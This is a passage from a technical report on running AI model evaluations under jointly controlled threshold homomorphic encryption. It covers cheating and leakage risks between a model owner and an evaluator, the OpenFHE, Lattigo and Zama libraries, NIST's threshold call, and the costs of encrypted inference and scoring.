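Even if both parties have the right ciphertext, either can change the result by altering the message it sends. In the toy example, subtracting the owner's 56 and the evaluator's 159 left 782, a score of 3. If the evaluator adds 256 to its message and sends 415, the subtraction leaves 526, a score of 2. The owner sees nothing unusual, because 415 looks as random as 159.

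An owner can cheat without knowing the true score. To add 20 correct answers, it can subtract 20Δ from its message, which turns a score of 143 into 163. *HE-OFT* shows that such a false message reveals nothing extra about the other party's data, because an honest party's message doesn't depend on the false one, so the damage is limited to the score.

One remedy is for each party to attach a zero-knowledge proof to its partial decryption. During key generation, each party published a value that depends on its share. The proof shows that the party knows a share matching that value, and that its partial decryption is the ciphertext's first entry times this share, plus noise within an agreed limit. In the toy example, the evaluator's product before noise is 190. A partial decryption of 159 contains noise of −31, but 415 would need noise of 225. If the limit is 31, the evaluator cannot prove that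 415 is valid.

The authentication codes in Zyskind and colleagues' protocol do the same with less work per value. The parties hold shares of a secret number α that neither knows. For every shared value x, they also hold shares of a tag, α times x. If α is 37 and the score is 3, the tag is 111, which wraps to 10 in arithmetic modulo 101. A party that changes the score from 3 to 2 must also lower the tag by 37, but it doesn't know α and has only a 1 in 101 chance of guessing it. With the large moduli used in practice, the chance is negligible.

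When a check on the tags fails, the honest party knows that the other cheated but may not be able to convince anyone else. *Robust and Verifiable MPC with Applications to Linear Machine Learning Inference* (2025) uses commitments to identify who cheated. Each server holds a commitment to the other servers' shares and updates it as the computation proceeds. When a server reveals a share, the others compare it with the commitment. If an owner and an evaluator published their commitments, a regulator could make the same comparison.

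### Who can withhold the score

These checks don't force a party to send its message. If an owner receives the evaluator's message first and sees a poor score, it has a reason to claim a technical fault and ask for another test.

The parties can avoid this by switching the score to the key of a neutral recipient, such as a regulator, who decrypts it and announces it to both. The owner must decide whether to take part before anyone knows the result, and cannot withdraw its message afterwards. The recipient can decrypt only the score, because its key opens nothing else. It could misreport the number, so the parties should ask it to prove that it decrypted correctly.

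The owner can still refuse at the start. It has probably run similar tests on its own model and may expect a bad result. *Arbitrary-Threshold Fully Homomorphic Encryption with Lower Complexity* notes that when decryption needs every share, one absent or hostile party can block it. In *HE-OFT*'s implementation, for example, a single offline client stops every query. Adding a third key holder can remove the owner's veto if any two of the three can decrypt.

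| | Both of two shares needed | Any two of three shares needed |
|---|---|---|
| Who can block the score | Either party alone | Any two holders together |
| Who can decrypt the owner's data without its consent | Nobody | The evaluator and the third holder |
| Who can decrypt the evaluator's data without its consent | Nobody | The owner and the third holder |
| What happens if one share is lost | No further decryption | The other two holders can continue |

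A party left out of a decryption may never learn of it, particularly with an asynchronous scheme like that of Cini and colleagues.

How serious this is depends on who has which ciphertexts. If the owner runs the model on plaintext weights, the evaluator and the third holder have no encrypted weights to decrypt, so the owner risks little by accepting a third share. The evaluator risks much more, because the owner has all the encrypted questions and needs only the third holder's help to read them. When the evaluator runs the model on encrypted weights and plaintext questions, the risks are reversed.

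When the weights are valuable or the questions are dangerous, two shares and a neutral recipient seem safer than three shares. The owner can still refuse, but only before it knows the score, and the parties can agree in advance that a refusal counts as a failed test. A third share makes more sense if the parties need a result even when one of them disappears and can find a holder that neither could pressure or bribe.

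### What approved scores still reveal

A score that both parties have approved still reveals something about the model, and repeated scores reveal more. *HE-OFT* measured this for its encrypted final layer. If the system returned the exact score of every class, a client could recover the whole layer with 769 queries, one more than the number of features. The system returns only the predicted label, so the client has to search for the points where the label changes. Building a copy that agrees with the original on 90% of inputs then takes 12,000 to 200,000 queries, depending on the task.

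These results fit a simple rule. For C classes, d features and a copy that disagrees with the original on a fraction ε of inputs, the number of queries is roughly

0.4·C·d/ε.

With 4 classes, 768 features and 10% disagreement, this gives about 12,300. A final layer is an easy target because it is linear. Copying a whole language model would take far more.

Test scores leak information in a similar way. Suppose the evaluator runs the same test twice but deliberately marks one question as wrong the second time. If the score drops from 143 to 142, the model got that question right. The evaluator has learned the result of an individual question, although the parties agreed to release only totals.

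Releasing only pass or fail slows this down but doesn't stop it. If the model passes a 200-question test, the evaluator can spoil the answer key for more and more questions until the model just fails. A binary search finds that point in about eight tests. The model is then one mark short, so the evaluator can replace a spoiled question with any other question, and the model will pass only if it answers that question correctly. The evaluator can repeat this to learn the result of one more question with each test. Rounding the score to the nearest ten has the same weakness, because the evaluator can move the total to the edge of a rounding interval.

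The owner can also exploit repeated tests by submitting slightly different versions of its model against the same hidden questions and keeping the changes that raise the score. After enough rounds, it has tuned the model to the test without seeing the questions. A pass/fail result gives the owner at most one bit of information per attempt, so coarse results help the evaluator here as well.

Adding random errors to the results is less useful. *HE-OFT* tried this on labels for a news-classification task with four classes. The randomness that reduced the copy's agreement with the original to 77% also reduced the accuracy of the system's own answers to 37%, which is worse than always guessing the most common class. The system also can't look for suspicious patterns in the queries, because they are encrypted. *HE-OFT* therefore relies on a query limit, which it sets by assuming that clients collude.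 With ten clients, nine might pool their answers, so keeping their total to 12,000 queries allows each client only about 1,300.

An owner and an evaluator need few results, so they can set a much lower limit. They could allow one release for each pair of committed model and committed question set, which would prevent the evaluator from openly changing one answer at a time. But the owner cannot tell an encrypted new question set from an old one with a single changed answer, so it must also limit the number of sets. The evaluator should limit the number of model versions for the same reason. Across ten releases, exact scores out of 200 could reveal at most 77 bits about the model, and pass/fail results at most 10. Either amount is far too little to copy a language model's weights, but could expose the model's answers to a few questions the owner considers sensitive.

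## How mature are the libraries and standards?

An owner and an evaluator could run a small jointly decrypted test today with either of two open-source libraries, OpenFHE and Lattigo. Both have threshold versions of BFV, BGV and CKKS. Alexandru and colleagues, whose team includes developers of both libraries, describe this threshold code as passively secure. It assumes that the parties follow the protocol, and it lacks the commitments and proofs that would stop one party from cancelling the other's key or altering the score. A third system, from the company Zama, withstands cheating but needs a larger group in which most parties are honest.

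### Making a key and decrypting with OpenFHE

OpenFHE is a C++ library with wrappers for Python and R. To build the joint key in a chain, as described earlier, the owner calls KeyGen and the evaluator passes the resulting public key to MultipartyKeyGen.

To decrypt the score ciphertext (a, b), the owner calls MultipartyDecryptLead and the evaluator calls MultipartyDecryptMain. Both functions use a, but only MultipartyDecryptLead uses b, so exactly one party must call it. MultipartyDecryptFusion then combines the two results into the score.

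Narasimhan's R packages wrap these functions, and one worked example counts records across several simulated sites under threshold BFV. Adding up correct answers is the same kind of calculation, so the example is a reasonable starting point for the last step of a test. The R code also checks the tag that OpenFHE attaches to every ciphertext and rejects contributions encrypted under the wrong key. This catches accidents but not a substituted ciphertext, because an encrypted weight carries the same tag as an encrypted score.

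Both libraries can also refresh a noisy ciphertext through a joint protocol instead of ordinary bootstrapping. Alexandru and colleagues list a general method and a more efficient one for exactly two parties. If an owner and an evaluator used either method, both would have to stay online throughout the test, and they could no longer check the score ciphertext just by recomputing it.

The status of two-out-of-three decryption is less clear. Alexandru and colleagues write that OpenFHE supports decryption by any t of n parties for all three schemes, but developers on the library's forum have called this feature experimental. The advice in one thread, *OpenFHE-Python*, is to look at "threshold decryption with aborts" and a small example.

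An abort here means a party drops out, and the other two then reconstruct its key share from Shamir shares. The feature therefore exists as a recovery procedure, rather than a polished way for any two of three parties to decrypt routinely. After one recovery, at least one of the remaining parties holds two of the three key shares. That party still can't decrypt alone, but a record of which shares were used no longer proves who took part.

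OpenFHE released version 1.5.1 in April 2026, and Narasimhan was still using it in October. Teams with an older version should upgrade because 1.5.1 fixes two multiparty faults, according to its release notes, *V1.5.1 (stable) is released*. In some cases the library had used too few polynomial coefficients for BGV and BFV, which made the encryption weaker than the user had requested. Some variants of BFV also decrypted incorrectly when several parties shared the key.

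### OpenFHE's noise settings

For BFV and BGV, the user chooses between two noise modes. The default, FIXED_NOISE_MULTIPARTY, adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 2²⁰ to each partial decryption. In the forum thread *Security Guarantees and Best Practices for FIXED_NOISE_MULTIPARTY vs. NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY*, a developer explains that this mode provides some security for a small number of decryptions, "like in the hundreds", but is not generally secure. NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY adds much larger noise and is meant for a large or unlimited number of decryptions.

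The estimate of "hundreds" of repeats is about right when the ciphertext noise is 2¹⁶, because the averaging formula, k ≈ (σ/B)², then gives about (2²⁰/2¹⁶)² = 256 repeats before an attacker can see that noise. With noise of 2¹⁰, the attacker would need about a million repeats, and with noise of 2²⁰, as in the earlier worked example, a single decryption would be enough. A few multiplications in sequence can push the noise past 2²⁰, but the default σ does not change with the computation.

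The fixed setting also has no proof. For 2¹⁴ coefficients and ciphertext noise of 2¹⁶, the bound nB/σ is 2¹⁰, but it must be far below 1 to guarantee anything. The developer says fixed noise may be enough in practice if the number of decryptions is limited, as it is in an evaluation. Two parties that distrust each other should still choose the flooding mode, unless they have calculated that the noise in their score ciphertext is very small.

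CKKS works differently. OpenFHE's *Security Notes for Homomorphic Encryption* state that the default configuration tolerates at least 128 decryptions of the same or related ciphertexts, and in practice at least 10,000. A compile-time setting, CKKS_M_FACTOR, raises this number. With a value of M, the library tolerates (M + 1)/2 times as many decryptions and loses

½·(log₂(M + 1) − 1)

bits of precision. Setting M to 7 therefore quadruples the number and costs one bit, as the averaging formula would suggest. But neither the default nor a higher setting gives provable IND-CPA^D security. For that, the user has to run the computation twice.

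The thread *Support for NOISE_FLOODING_MULTIPARTY in threshold CKKS?* gives the procedure for several parties.

1. Run the computation in noise-estimation mode to measure the approximation noise.
2. Multiply that estimate by the number of parties, to allow for the worst case.
3. Run the real computation in evaluation mode, with flooding switched on for decryption and the library compiled for 128-bit words.

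The multiparty noise setting for BFV and BGV does not apply to CKKS. A developer who converts a BFV program to CKKS and keeps that setting might wrongly assume that it still provides noise flooding.

The first pass also needs inputs, so rivals would have to use mock weights and questions and make sure that the real ones don't produce more noise. Narasimhan notes that OpenFHE 1.5.1 does not include Alexandru and colleagues' application-aware framework, which would check that the parties run the computation they chose the parameters for.

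Narasimhan's packages, described in October 2026, run threshold CKKS in the default mode, without the two passes, and Narasimhan does not claim IND-CPA^D security for them. That is reasonable for demonstrations among cooperating hospitals. Narasimhan advises anyone who releases CKKS results to a party that also sees the ciphertexts to follow OpenFHE's flooding instructions. This advice applies to an owner and an evaluator who decrypt together, since both see the ciphertexts and the results.

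OpenFHE's EvalSum function, which adds up the numbers in a ciphertext, can leave extra information in the slots that don't hold the sum. The application developer is responsible for clearing those slots. Masking them uses one level of depth. In BFV, the developer can instead fill them with random numbers as the last step.

### Lattigo

Lattigo is a Go library. According to Tune Insight's *Discover our contribution to homomorphic encryption with Lattigo*, a laboratory at the Swiss university EPFL started it in 2019, and the company took it over in 2021. Tune Insight's product page *Lattigo* explains that the company also uses the library for the encrypted operations in its own products.

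Decryption in Lattigo requires every party by default, but the parties can choose a lower threshold or send the result to an outside recipient. Users set the amount of flooding noise, and the default in version 5 was far too small to stop Checri and colleagues' attack.

Under the library's security policy, Tune Insight's *Security*, CKKS users should call DecodePublic, which rounds a result to a precision they choose, before sharing that result with outsiders. To find a safe precision, they run the computation on many sample inputs and record how far each result differs from the unencrypted calculation. The rounding can hide the noise from someone who sees only the published score, but not from the other key holder, who sees the unrounded value.

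Lattigo's *Security doc update*, a proposed revision of the policy, acknowledges that threshold decryption requires flooding noise and promises a tool for estimating how much noise a computation produces. It also argues that the IND-CPA standard is enough for many applications. It is enough for a client who decrypts its own data, but not for two rivals with a joint key.

### Zama's key management system

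Zama's system holds the decryption key for a blockchain service that computes on TFHE ciphertexts. Zama lists 13 nodes run by independent organisations, including Ledger, Fireblocks and Etherscan. The nodes generated the live service's key together, and Zama calls this the largest robust multiparty protocol in production. "Robust" means the honest nodes still get the correct result when others cheat or go offline. Zama says the system tolerates up to a third of the nodes being malicious.

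Each node runs inside an Amazon enclave, and Amazon's key storage releases the encrypted key shares only to enclaves running the approved software. Amazon would have to collude with node operators to defeat both layers. This is stronger than an enclave alone, though all 13 nodes depend on Amazon's hardware.

Robustness suits the blockchain service, which needs decryption to continue whatever any single operator does. It conflicts with the needs of an owner and an evaluator, who are rivals and must each be able to stop decryption. If fewer than a third of the parties may cheat, a group needs at least four members to tolerate one cheater. The other three must be able to finish without the cheater, so any three members could also decrypt the owner's weights when the owner objects.

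The code and specification are public. Zama's main repository covers TFHE, and a separate snapshot that Zama prepared for NIST adds BFV and BGV. The snapshot supports two decryption methods, one that uses flooding noise and one that splits the value into bits inside a multiparty computation. Zama does not actively maintain the snapshot and refers users to the main repository.

| | OpenFHE | Lattigo | Zama's system |
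|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold schemes | BFV, BGV, CKKS | BFV, BGV, CKKS | TFHE, with BFV and BGV in the snapshot |
| Protection against cheating | None | None | Tolerates up to a third of the parties |
| Veto for each of two parties | Yes | Yes | No, since it needs a larger group |
| Licence | BSD 2-clause | Apache 2.0 | Public source, with possible patent claims |
| Example of use | Narasimhan's R packages | Tune Insight's products | 13-node blockchain service |

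### NIST's call for threshold schemes

No official standard for threshold homomorphic encryption exists yet. NIST took a first step in January 2026 with *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026), which invites teams to submit threshold schemes for public study. The call also covers signatures, ordinary encryption and zero-knowledge proofs. A full submission includes a technical specification, an open-source reference implementation, a report on experiments and notes on patent claims.

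The call requires at least about 128 bits of security against ordinary computers and about 40 bits of statistical security. The 2⁻⁴⁰ bound in the earlier flooding example would meet the statistical requirement, but the parameters Hu and colleagues chose for *Ajax* give only about 30 bits. Teams must prove that their threshold schemes withstand parties who cheat, argue that the schemes withstand an attacker who decides during the protocol which parties to corrupt, and discuss how to recover after a break-in.

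Before submitting a package to NIST, each team has to present its plan in a write-up and a talk. *Threshold Call, Previews, Workshop* (Brandão, 2026) gives the original timetable, with three preview rounds in January, April and June and packages due in October. The schedule slipped, and the last preview talks were on 13 October. By then, NIST had collected 60 write-ups, but in November it still had not confirmed a deadline for packages. Five teams are in the homomorphic encryption category.

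| Team | Members | Preview round | Proposal | Possible patents reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PANTHERIA | 26 | First | Threshold BFV, BGV and a bitwise scheme | Yes |
| Zama | 13 | First | Threshold TFHE, BFV and BGV | Yes |
| Kryptallage | 16 | Third | Threshold homomorphic encryption | No |
| MOZI | 6 | Third | Threshold homomorphic encryption | No |
| Tulva | 6 | Third | Threshold homomorphic encryption | No |

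PANTHERIA, Alexandru and colleagues' project, looks the most promising for an owner and an evaluator. The team plans to support groups of two, three and up to 64 parties, including groups in which most members cheat. Decryption would use Zyskind and colleagues' rounding protocol, which detects false messages even between two parties. The team intends to build reference implementations in at least one of OpenFHE, Lattigo and the Rust library Poulpy, so a successful submission could give users working code fairly soon. Zama's proposal requires more than two-thirds of the parties to be honest. Cini and colleagues' Tulva scheme, which shares its name with the last team, needs a trusted dealer.

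PANTHERIA's new actively secure schemes leave out CKKS, and its write-up describes CKKS only as existing, passively secure code. Zama's proposal also leaves out CKKS, and Cini and colleagues' method doesn't work with it. This is a considerable gap for AI evaluation, because CKKS suits neural networks best. To work around this, the parties could run the model in CKKS and convert the score to an exact scheme before decrypting it. OpenFHE can switch ciphertexts between CKKS and the bitwise schemes, but it doesn't list this among its multiparty features, so the parties might have to work out for themselves how to generate the conversion keys jointly.

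### What a submission certifies

Submitting a scheme to NIST doesn't certify that it is secure. After a period of public analysis, NIST intends to write a report that characterises the submitted schemes and may recommend further steps. In the call, NIST does not promise to select or standardise any of them, and it states that naming a product there implies no endorsement. The current write-up of PANTHERIA is only a plan. PANTHERIA's scope and techniques may still change, and its performance has not yet been measured. If a supplier advertised a system as "submitted to NIST", the evaluator would still have to ask who had examined the proofs and the code.

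Patents need a separate check, because a "no" in the table means only that the team reported no patents in its write-up. NIST has asked patent holders to come forward, but they don't have to reply, and NIST has not done its own search. Duality Technologies, which employs several of OpenFHE's developers, holds US patent 11,962,679 on threshold key generation for homomorphic encryption. Fhenix has filed provisional patent applications for a variant of BFV that PANTHERIA plans to use.

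An open-source licence may not protect users from patent claims. OpenFHE's BSD 2-clause licence doesn't mention patents. Lattigo's Apache 2.0 licence grants rights to patents that its contributors hold on their own contributions, but not to other companies' patents. A firm that plans to sell evaluations should get legal advice on joint key generation before building a product around it.

### What rivals would have to add

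The most urgent addition is protection against a party that cheats during key generation. Lattigo looks like the better base for this, because its parties can commit to their contributions beforehand, which OpenFHE's chain does not allow. OpenFHE has a ready-made flooding mode for BFV and BGV, but calculating the right amount of noise for Lattigo should be easier than redesigning OpenFHE's key generation. With either library, the parties would also need proofs for their partial decryptions, or another way to detect a false one.

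They would also have to build the connection between their machines. Narasimhan's packages leave network transport, identity checks, protection against replayed messages, audit records and storage of the key shares to whoever deploys them. The proposed revision of Lattigo's policy recommends sending ciphertexts only over private, authenticated channels, changing keys regularly, proving that encrypted inputs are valid and having independent parties repeat the computation. For a single evaluation, making new keys is easy, but developing the proofs would take substantial work.

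Independent reviews are scarce. The consultancy ELCA reviewed Lattigo 2.0.0 in November 2020, more than three years before Checri and colleagues published their attack, and found no critical or high-risk problems in the time it had. C4DT's *Lattigo*, a page from an EPFL research centre, describes a later version that supported only BFV and CKKS and needed every party to take part in decryption, so the review presumably did not cover threshold BGV or decryption by a subset of the parties. Zama also mentioned audits when it announced its test network, but an audit of a 13-node service would provide little evidence about a two-party test. An owner with valuable weights should pay for a review of the exact version, settings and added code that both parties will run.

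Safer defaults would help even careful users. A library could block partial decryption until the user supplies a bound on the ciphertext noise and a maximum number of releases. It could then use those two values to set the flooding noise, count each release, and send only the coefficient that holds the score. For now, the owner and the evaluator have to write these checks themselves, and each should run its own copy on the machine that holds its key share.

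## What does a jointly controlled evaluation cost?

Splitting the key adds some set-up traffic, one short message from each party and a slightly larger modulus. Running the model under encryption takes thousands of times as much computation as running it normally, whether or not the key is split. The parties can therefore save much more by encrypting less of the test than by finding a faster way to share the key.

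### Sharing the key

*HE-OFT* lists the set-up traffic for a threshold CKKS system with 2¹⁵ coefficients per polynomial. Each party sends 344 MiB once: 4.25 MiB for the joint public key, 102 MiB for the relinearisation key and 238 MiB for seven rotation keys. These amounts don't depend on the number of parties. An owner and an evaluator could each send their part in about three seconds over a 1 Gbit/s line. If the computation needs bootstrapping, the extra keys come to 8.70 GiB and took 46 seconds to generate, so even the full set-up takes only minutes.

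To decrypt the score, each party sends one polynomial. With 2¹⁵ coefficients of 100 bits each, the message takes up

2¹⁵ × 100 / 8 = 409,600 bytes,

or about 0.4 MB. The messages in *HE-OFT* are 0.5 MiB, which is two 64-bit machine words per coefficient. If the parties send only the coefficient that holds the score, as recommended earlier, the message shrinks to 13 bytes.

The number of parties barely affects the time the computation itself takes. In *HE-OFT*, multiplying two ciphertexts took 38.4 ms with five parties and 39.2 ms with twenty. The number of coefficients matters much more. The same multiplication took 39.0 ms with 2¹⁴ coefficients, 82.5 ms with 2¹⁵ and 174.9 ms with 2¹⁶. If flooding noise forces the parties to double the number of coefficients, the test takes about twice as long.

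Encrypted language models already use 2¹⁶ coefficients. *Cachemir* (2026), a system for generating text under encryption, combines them with a 1,763-bit modulus, about the largest that 128-bit security allows. Reserving another 58 bits of that modulus would leave room for roughly one fewer multiplication between bootstraps, a small loss that is preferable to doubling the number of coefficients again.

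### Running a language model on encrypted questions

A language model first processes the whole prompt, a step called prefill, and then generates its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. A multiple-choice test needs only prefill, because the next-token scores it produces already show which option the model ranks highest.

Encrypted prefill became much faster during 2026. In January, *Scaling up Privacy-Preserving ML* (Park, Park and colleagues, 2026) ran a model with 7 billion weights on long prompts with only the end encrypted. In September, Fan, Chen and colleagues (2026) described Themis, an open-source system for a model with 8 billion weights. In November, *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presented a compiler that automatically divides such a computation among several graphics cards. All three systems use CKKS and keep the weights in plaintext.

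| System | Model | Encrypted input | Hardware | Time for the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Park and colleagues | Llama-2-7B | Last 128 of 4,096 tokens | 8 RTX 4090 | 85 s |
| Fan and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 366.4 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 1 H100 | 94.5 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 8 H100 | 25.3 s |
| You and colleagues | Llama-3-8B | 128 tokens | 8 RTX PRO 6000 | 21.6 s |

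For comparison, an H100 can read the model's 16 GB of ordinary weights from memory in about 5 ms, and would probably process an unencrypted prompt of this length in about 10 ms. Encryption still makes the model roughly ten thousand times slower on one card, but a minute and a half is a tolerable wait for an evaluation.

Much of the recent progress came from handling the weights better. Before the computer can multiply a plaintext weight by a ciphertext, it has to encode the weight as a polynomial. Fan and colleagues found that encoding took 30 of the 41 seconds that an earlier design spent on weight multiplication in the first layer. They cut the 41 seconds to 5.3 by reusing each encoded weight for several ciphertexts. *AEGIS* (2026) instead stores all the weights already encoded, which cut one step of a smaller model from 354 to 270 seconds but uses a lot of memory.

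The encrypted model also differs slightly from the model the owner sells. CKKS can only add and multiply, so Fan and colleagues replace functions such as the exponential with polynomials that are accurate within a certain range. They set the range by running the model on ordinary text and adding a safety margin, but caution that a new input can still fall outside it. This is a particular concern for safety tests, whose questions are often deliberately strange. Before the test, the owner should run the polynomial version in plaintext on unusual public questions and compare its answers with the original's.

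Questions that need a written answer take far longer. Park and colleagues needed 33 seconds for each output token. At that rate, a reasoning model that wrote 1,000 tokens per answer would take about nine hours per question, or 76 days for 200 questions.

A joint key also makes generating text harder, because each token depends on the previous one and neither party can read that token alone. The parties would have to either decrypt every token together, which reveals the model's answers, or choose each token under encryption. *Static Bootstrap Placement for Encrypted Language Model Decoding* (2026) presents the first system to run the whole generation loop under CKKS on a GPU server. With GPT-2 small, a 2019 model with about 124 million weights, processing the prompt took 4,630 seconds and generating each token took 544 seconds. An answer of 200 tokens would take more than a day.

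### Encrypting the weights as well

If the evaluator or a cloud company runs the model, the owner has to encrypt its weights. With 2¹⁶ coefficients and a 1,600-bit modulus, a ciphertext of two polynomials takes up

2 × 2¹⁶ × 1,600 / 8 ≈ 26.2 million bytes.

The ciphertext holds 2¹⁵ values, so each weight takes 800 bytes, and 7 billion weights take 5.6 TB. Unencrypted 16-bit weights would take 14 GB, one four-hundredth as much. Uploading 5.6 TB over a 1 Gbit/s line takes about 12 hours, and holding it in memory would take 70 H100 cards. The earlier estimate of just over two terabytes came from a shallow network with smaller parameters.

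The owner can reduce this, because a weight doesn't need the full modulus if the computer multiplies it only once before the next bootstrap. If the parties schedule all these multiplications for when about 160 bits of modulus remain, each weight takes 80 bytes and the model takes 560 GB. A data centre can manage that, but the schedule limits where the bootstraps can go.

Computation also takes longer. The secret classifier in *HE-OFT* exists only as a ciphertext, and applying it took 39.0 ms for an encrypted query and 5.4 ms for a plaintext one, so multiplying two ciphertexts took about seven times as long as multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext. In the system by Fan and colleagues, multiplying by the weights takes about 170 of the 366 seconds per question, if every layer behaves like the first. If that part took seven times as long, each question would take about 1,390 seconds, or 23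 minutes. This estimate may well be too low, because the system's speed depends on reusing encoded plaintext weights.

*PrivDNN* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2024) saves most of this work by encrypting only part of an image classifier. The model owner encrypts the neurons that matter most for accuracy and sends the rest to the data owner in plaintext. The data owner runs the network, multiplies the encrypted neurons' outputs by a random number to disguise them, and sends them to the model owner for decryption. This cut running time and memory by up to 97% compared with encrypting the whole network.

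An owner of valuable weights would probably find this unacceptable, because most of the weights are no longer secret. The encrypted weights may not be safe either. *Feasibility of Homomorphic Inference for a Genomic Foundation Model* (2026) describes a different system, in which a client decrypts intermediate values and encrypts them again, and warns that an attacker can then recover the weights of each segment by ordinary regression. The same method seems likely to work on *PrivDNN*, because the data owner there also sees the inputs and outputs of the encrypted neurons.

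### Refreshing ciphertexts together

In interactive bootstrapping, the key holders refresh a ciphertext together, which takes much less computation than ordinary bootstrapping. *Investigating Privacy Attacks in the Gray-Box Setting to Enhance Collaborative Learning Schemes* (2024) outlines the method for threshold CKKS. The parties mask their partial decryptions and later cancel the masks under encryption.

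Suppose a nearly exhausted ciphertext holds the value 3.

1. The owner picks a random mask of 40 and the evaluator one of 21. Each includes its mask in its partial decryption.
2. They combine the results and see 3 + 40 + 21 = 64. The evaluator can subtract its own 21, but the owner's 40 still hides the 3 from it.
3. They write 64 into a new ciphertext with the full modulus. The owner adds an encryption of −40 and the evaluator adds an encryption of −21.

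The new ciphertext holds 3 again, with little noise and plenty of room for further multiplications.

Real masks must be far larger than the values they hide, but they must not wrap around the old modulus, because that would leave an error in the ciphertext with the larger modulus. In *Distributed / Multiparty Bootstrapping*, a thread on OpenFHE's forum, a developer explains that the masks need at least 128 bits. The parties therefore have to refresh a ciphertext while it still has about three levels left.

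*HE-OFT* measured interactive and server-only bootstrapping on one processor core. Choosing the largest of four encrypted scores took 31.2 seconds with interactive bootstrapping and 400.8 seconds with server-only bootstrapping. For a hundred scores, the times were 113 and 1,468 seconds. But with ten parties, the interactive version transferred about 1.6 GiB for that one choice, so server-only bootstrapping uses less total traffic from about the sixth query onward, even counting its keys.

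Interactive refreshes would create heavy traffic for a language model. The figures for a hundred scores work out at about 2.6 MiB per party per refresh. The GPT-2 system needs 1,072 bootstraps for each generated token, so two parties who replaced each bootstrap with an interactive refresh would exchange roughly 5.5 GiB per token. Both would also have to stay online throughout, and a dropped connection on either side would stop the test.

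Interactive bootstrapping loses its speed advantage if the parties have good hardware. A single H100 can bootstrap a full ciphertext in 18.8 ms (You et al.), less time than a message takes to cross an ocean and back. Bootstrapping is also becoming fast on ordinary processors. *TUTTI* (Köstler and Guimarães, 2026) bootstraps a ciphertext with 256 numbers in 15 to 34 ms on 32 processor threads. Its method needs keys with a special block structure, and adding two such keys together generally destroys that structure, so the parties would first need another way to generate a joint key. Still, interactive bootstrapping now looks worthwhile mainly for small tests on ordinary processors with a fast connection between the parties.

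### A small classifier

Suppose the evaluator wants to test an image classifier on 512 secret pictures, and the owner runs it with plaintext weights. *Towards Deep Encrypted Training* (Njungle, Jahns and Kinsy, 2026) reports running ResNet-20, a small network with about 270,000 weights, on encrypted pictures from ten categories. A batch of 512 took about 76 minutes, or 8.86 seconds per picture, and used 99 GB of memory. The deeper ResNet-34 took 28.14 seconds per picture and used 247 GB.

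The computer then has to find the highest of the ten category scores for each picture. It can do this for all 512 pictures together, because a comparison acts on every number in a ciphertext at once. With the ten scores padded to 16, the batch needs 8,192 places, and a ciphertext of the kind used in *HE-OFT* has 16,384. A single choice among 14 classes took 832 seconds in that paper, so one knockout tournament of comparisons for the whole batch should take about 14 minutes on one core. Doing one picture at a time could take far longer than running the network.

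Marking and decryption add little time, so the test takes about an hour and a half. Encrypting the weights too would need only about 216 MB of storage, and the network would finish within nine hours even if everything ran seven times slower. Two organisations willing to wait that long could do this today if they also added the protections against cheating that the libraries lack.

Evaluating text classifiers is also feasible. You et al. ran BERT-Base, a text model with about 110 million weights, in 4.94 seconds on eight H100 cards, so 1,000 short texts would take 82 minutes. If the owner's only secret is a final layer trained on top of a public model, as in *HE-OFT*, the evaluator can run the public part in plaintext. Choosing among four classes then takes 443 seconds per text on one core. Nearly all of that time is spent on comparisons, and batching would spread it over multiple texts.

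### Two hundred multiple-choice questions

Based on the timings by You and colleagues, an 8-billion-weight model running on its owner's machines would take about 84 minutes to answer 200 questions on eight H100 cards, or just over five hours on one. Renting the single card at an assumed $3 per hour would cost about $16. The open-source system by Fan and colleagues would take 20 hours. The computer can again choose all the answers in one tournament, since 200 questions with four options have only 800 scores. Even choosing from a model's entire vocabulary is fairly quick on a GPU. *MOAI* (2026) reports 2.5 seconds for finding the largest of 128,256 encrypted scores.

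These estimates come from separate systems, which would take real work to connect. *HE-OFT* reports finding no GPU library that bootstraps under jointly generated keys. The arithmetic is the same as with an ordinary key, but someone has to generate the joint keys in the format that the fast GPU code expects. The 128-token limit also leaves only about 100 words for the question, the options and any instructions.

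The most capable models are much larger. If running time grew in proportion to size, the same test on a model with 400 billion weights would take about 70 hours on eight cards, and in practice it would need more cards to hold the weights. Many evaluations also ask a model to reason at length or use tools, and these evaluations would take months at current speeds. If the weights had to be encrypted, testing even the 8-billion-weight model would take more than three days on one card, by the estimate above, and over six terabytes of storage at full modulus. A jointly controlled language-model test is therefore a reasonable research project for a small model and short questions, but it is not yet practical for a frontier model.

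### Only the scoring

The parties can avoid nearly all of this computation by running the model elsewhere, for example in a secure enclave like those in the trials described earlier, and encrypting only the scoring. In April, Bicakci (2026) suggested such a hybrid in *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model*, for a public agency that uses a language model to help assess grant applications and wants to keep the model and its scoring rubric secret. In the main design, an enclave runs the model and signs a record linking the application, model, rubric and result. Bicakci considers homomorphic encryption of the whole model impractical, but suggests that it or multiparty computation could protect smaller steps such as adding up scores. This suggestion is brief and has no implementation.

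Scoring a multiple-choice test is simple and requires no comparisons or bootstraps. The enclave writes each of the model's choices as four numbers, with a 1 for the chosen option and 0 for the others, and encrypts all 800 numbers under the joint public key. The evaluator encrypts its answer key in the same form. Multiplying the two ciphertexts leaves a 1 wherever the model chose correctly, and adding up all the positions gives the score.

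*HE-OFT* reports CKKS timings of 39.0 ms for the multiplication and 33.1 ms for a rotation with 2¹⁴ coefficients. Thirteen rotations add up all 8,192 positions and leave the same total in each, with no partial sums. The scoring therefore takes about half a second on one core. It would take little more than a second even if flooding doubled the number of coefficients.

Published measurements of similar calculations are in the same range. *FHAUC* (Baykara, Ünal and Akgün, 2024) computed the AUC, a measure of how well a classifier ranks positive cases above negative ones, from 100 parties' encrypted test results in 0.68 seconds. All the parties hold the same private key, so none has a veto, but the same arithmetic would work under a joint key. *PP-STAT* (2025), a system for encrypted statistics, shows why avoiding bootstraps matters. On an ordinary processor, an addition took 6 ms, a multiplication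 196 ms and a bootstrap 43 seconds.

Each party can also easily check the score ciphertext by recomputing it, as described earlier, because the calculation takes only half a second. The enclave can sign a hash of the encrypted choices so that both parties start from the same inputs.

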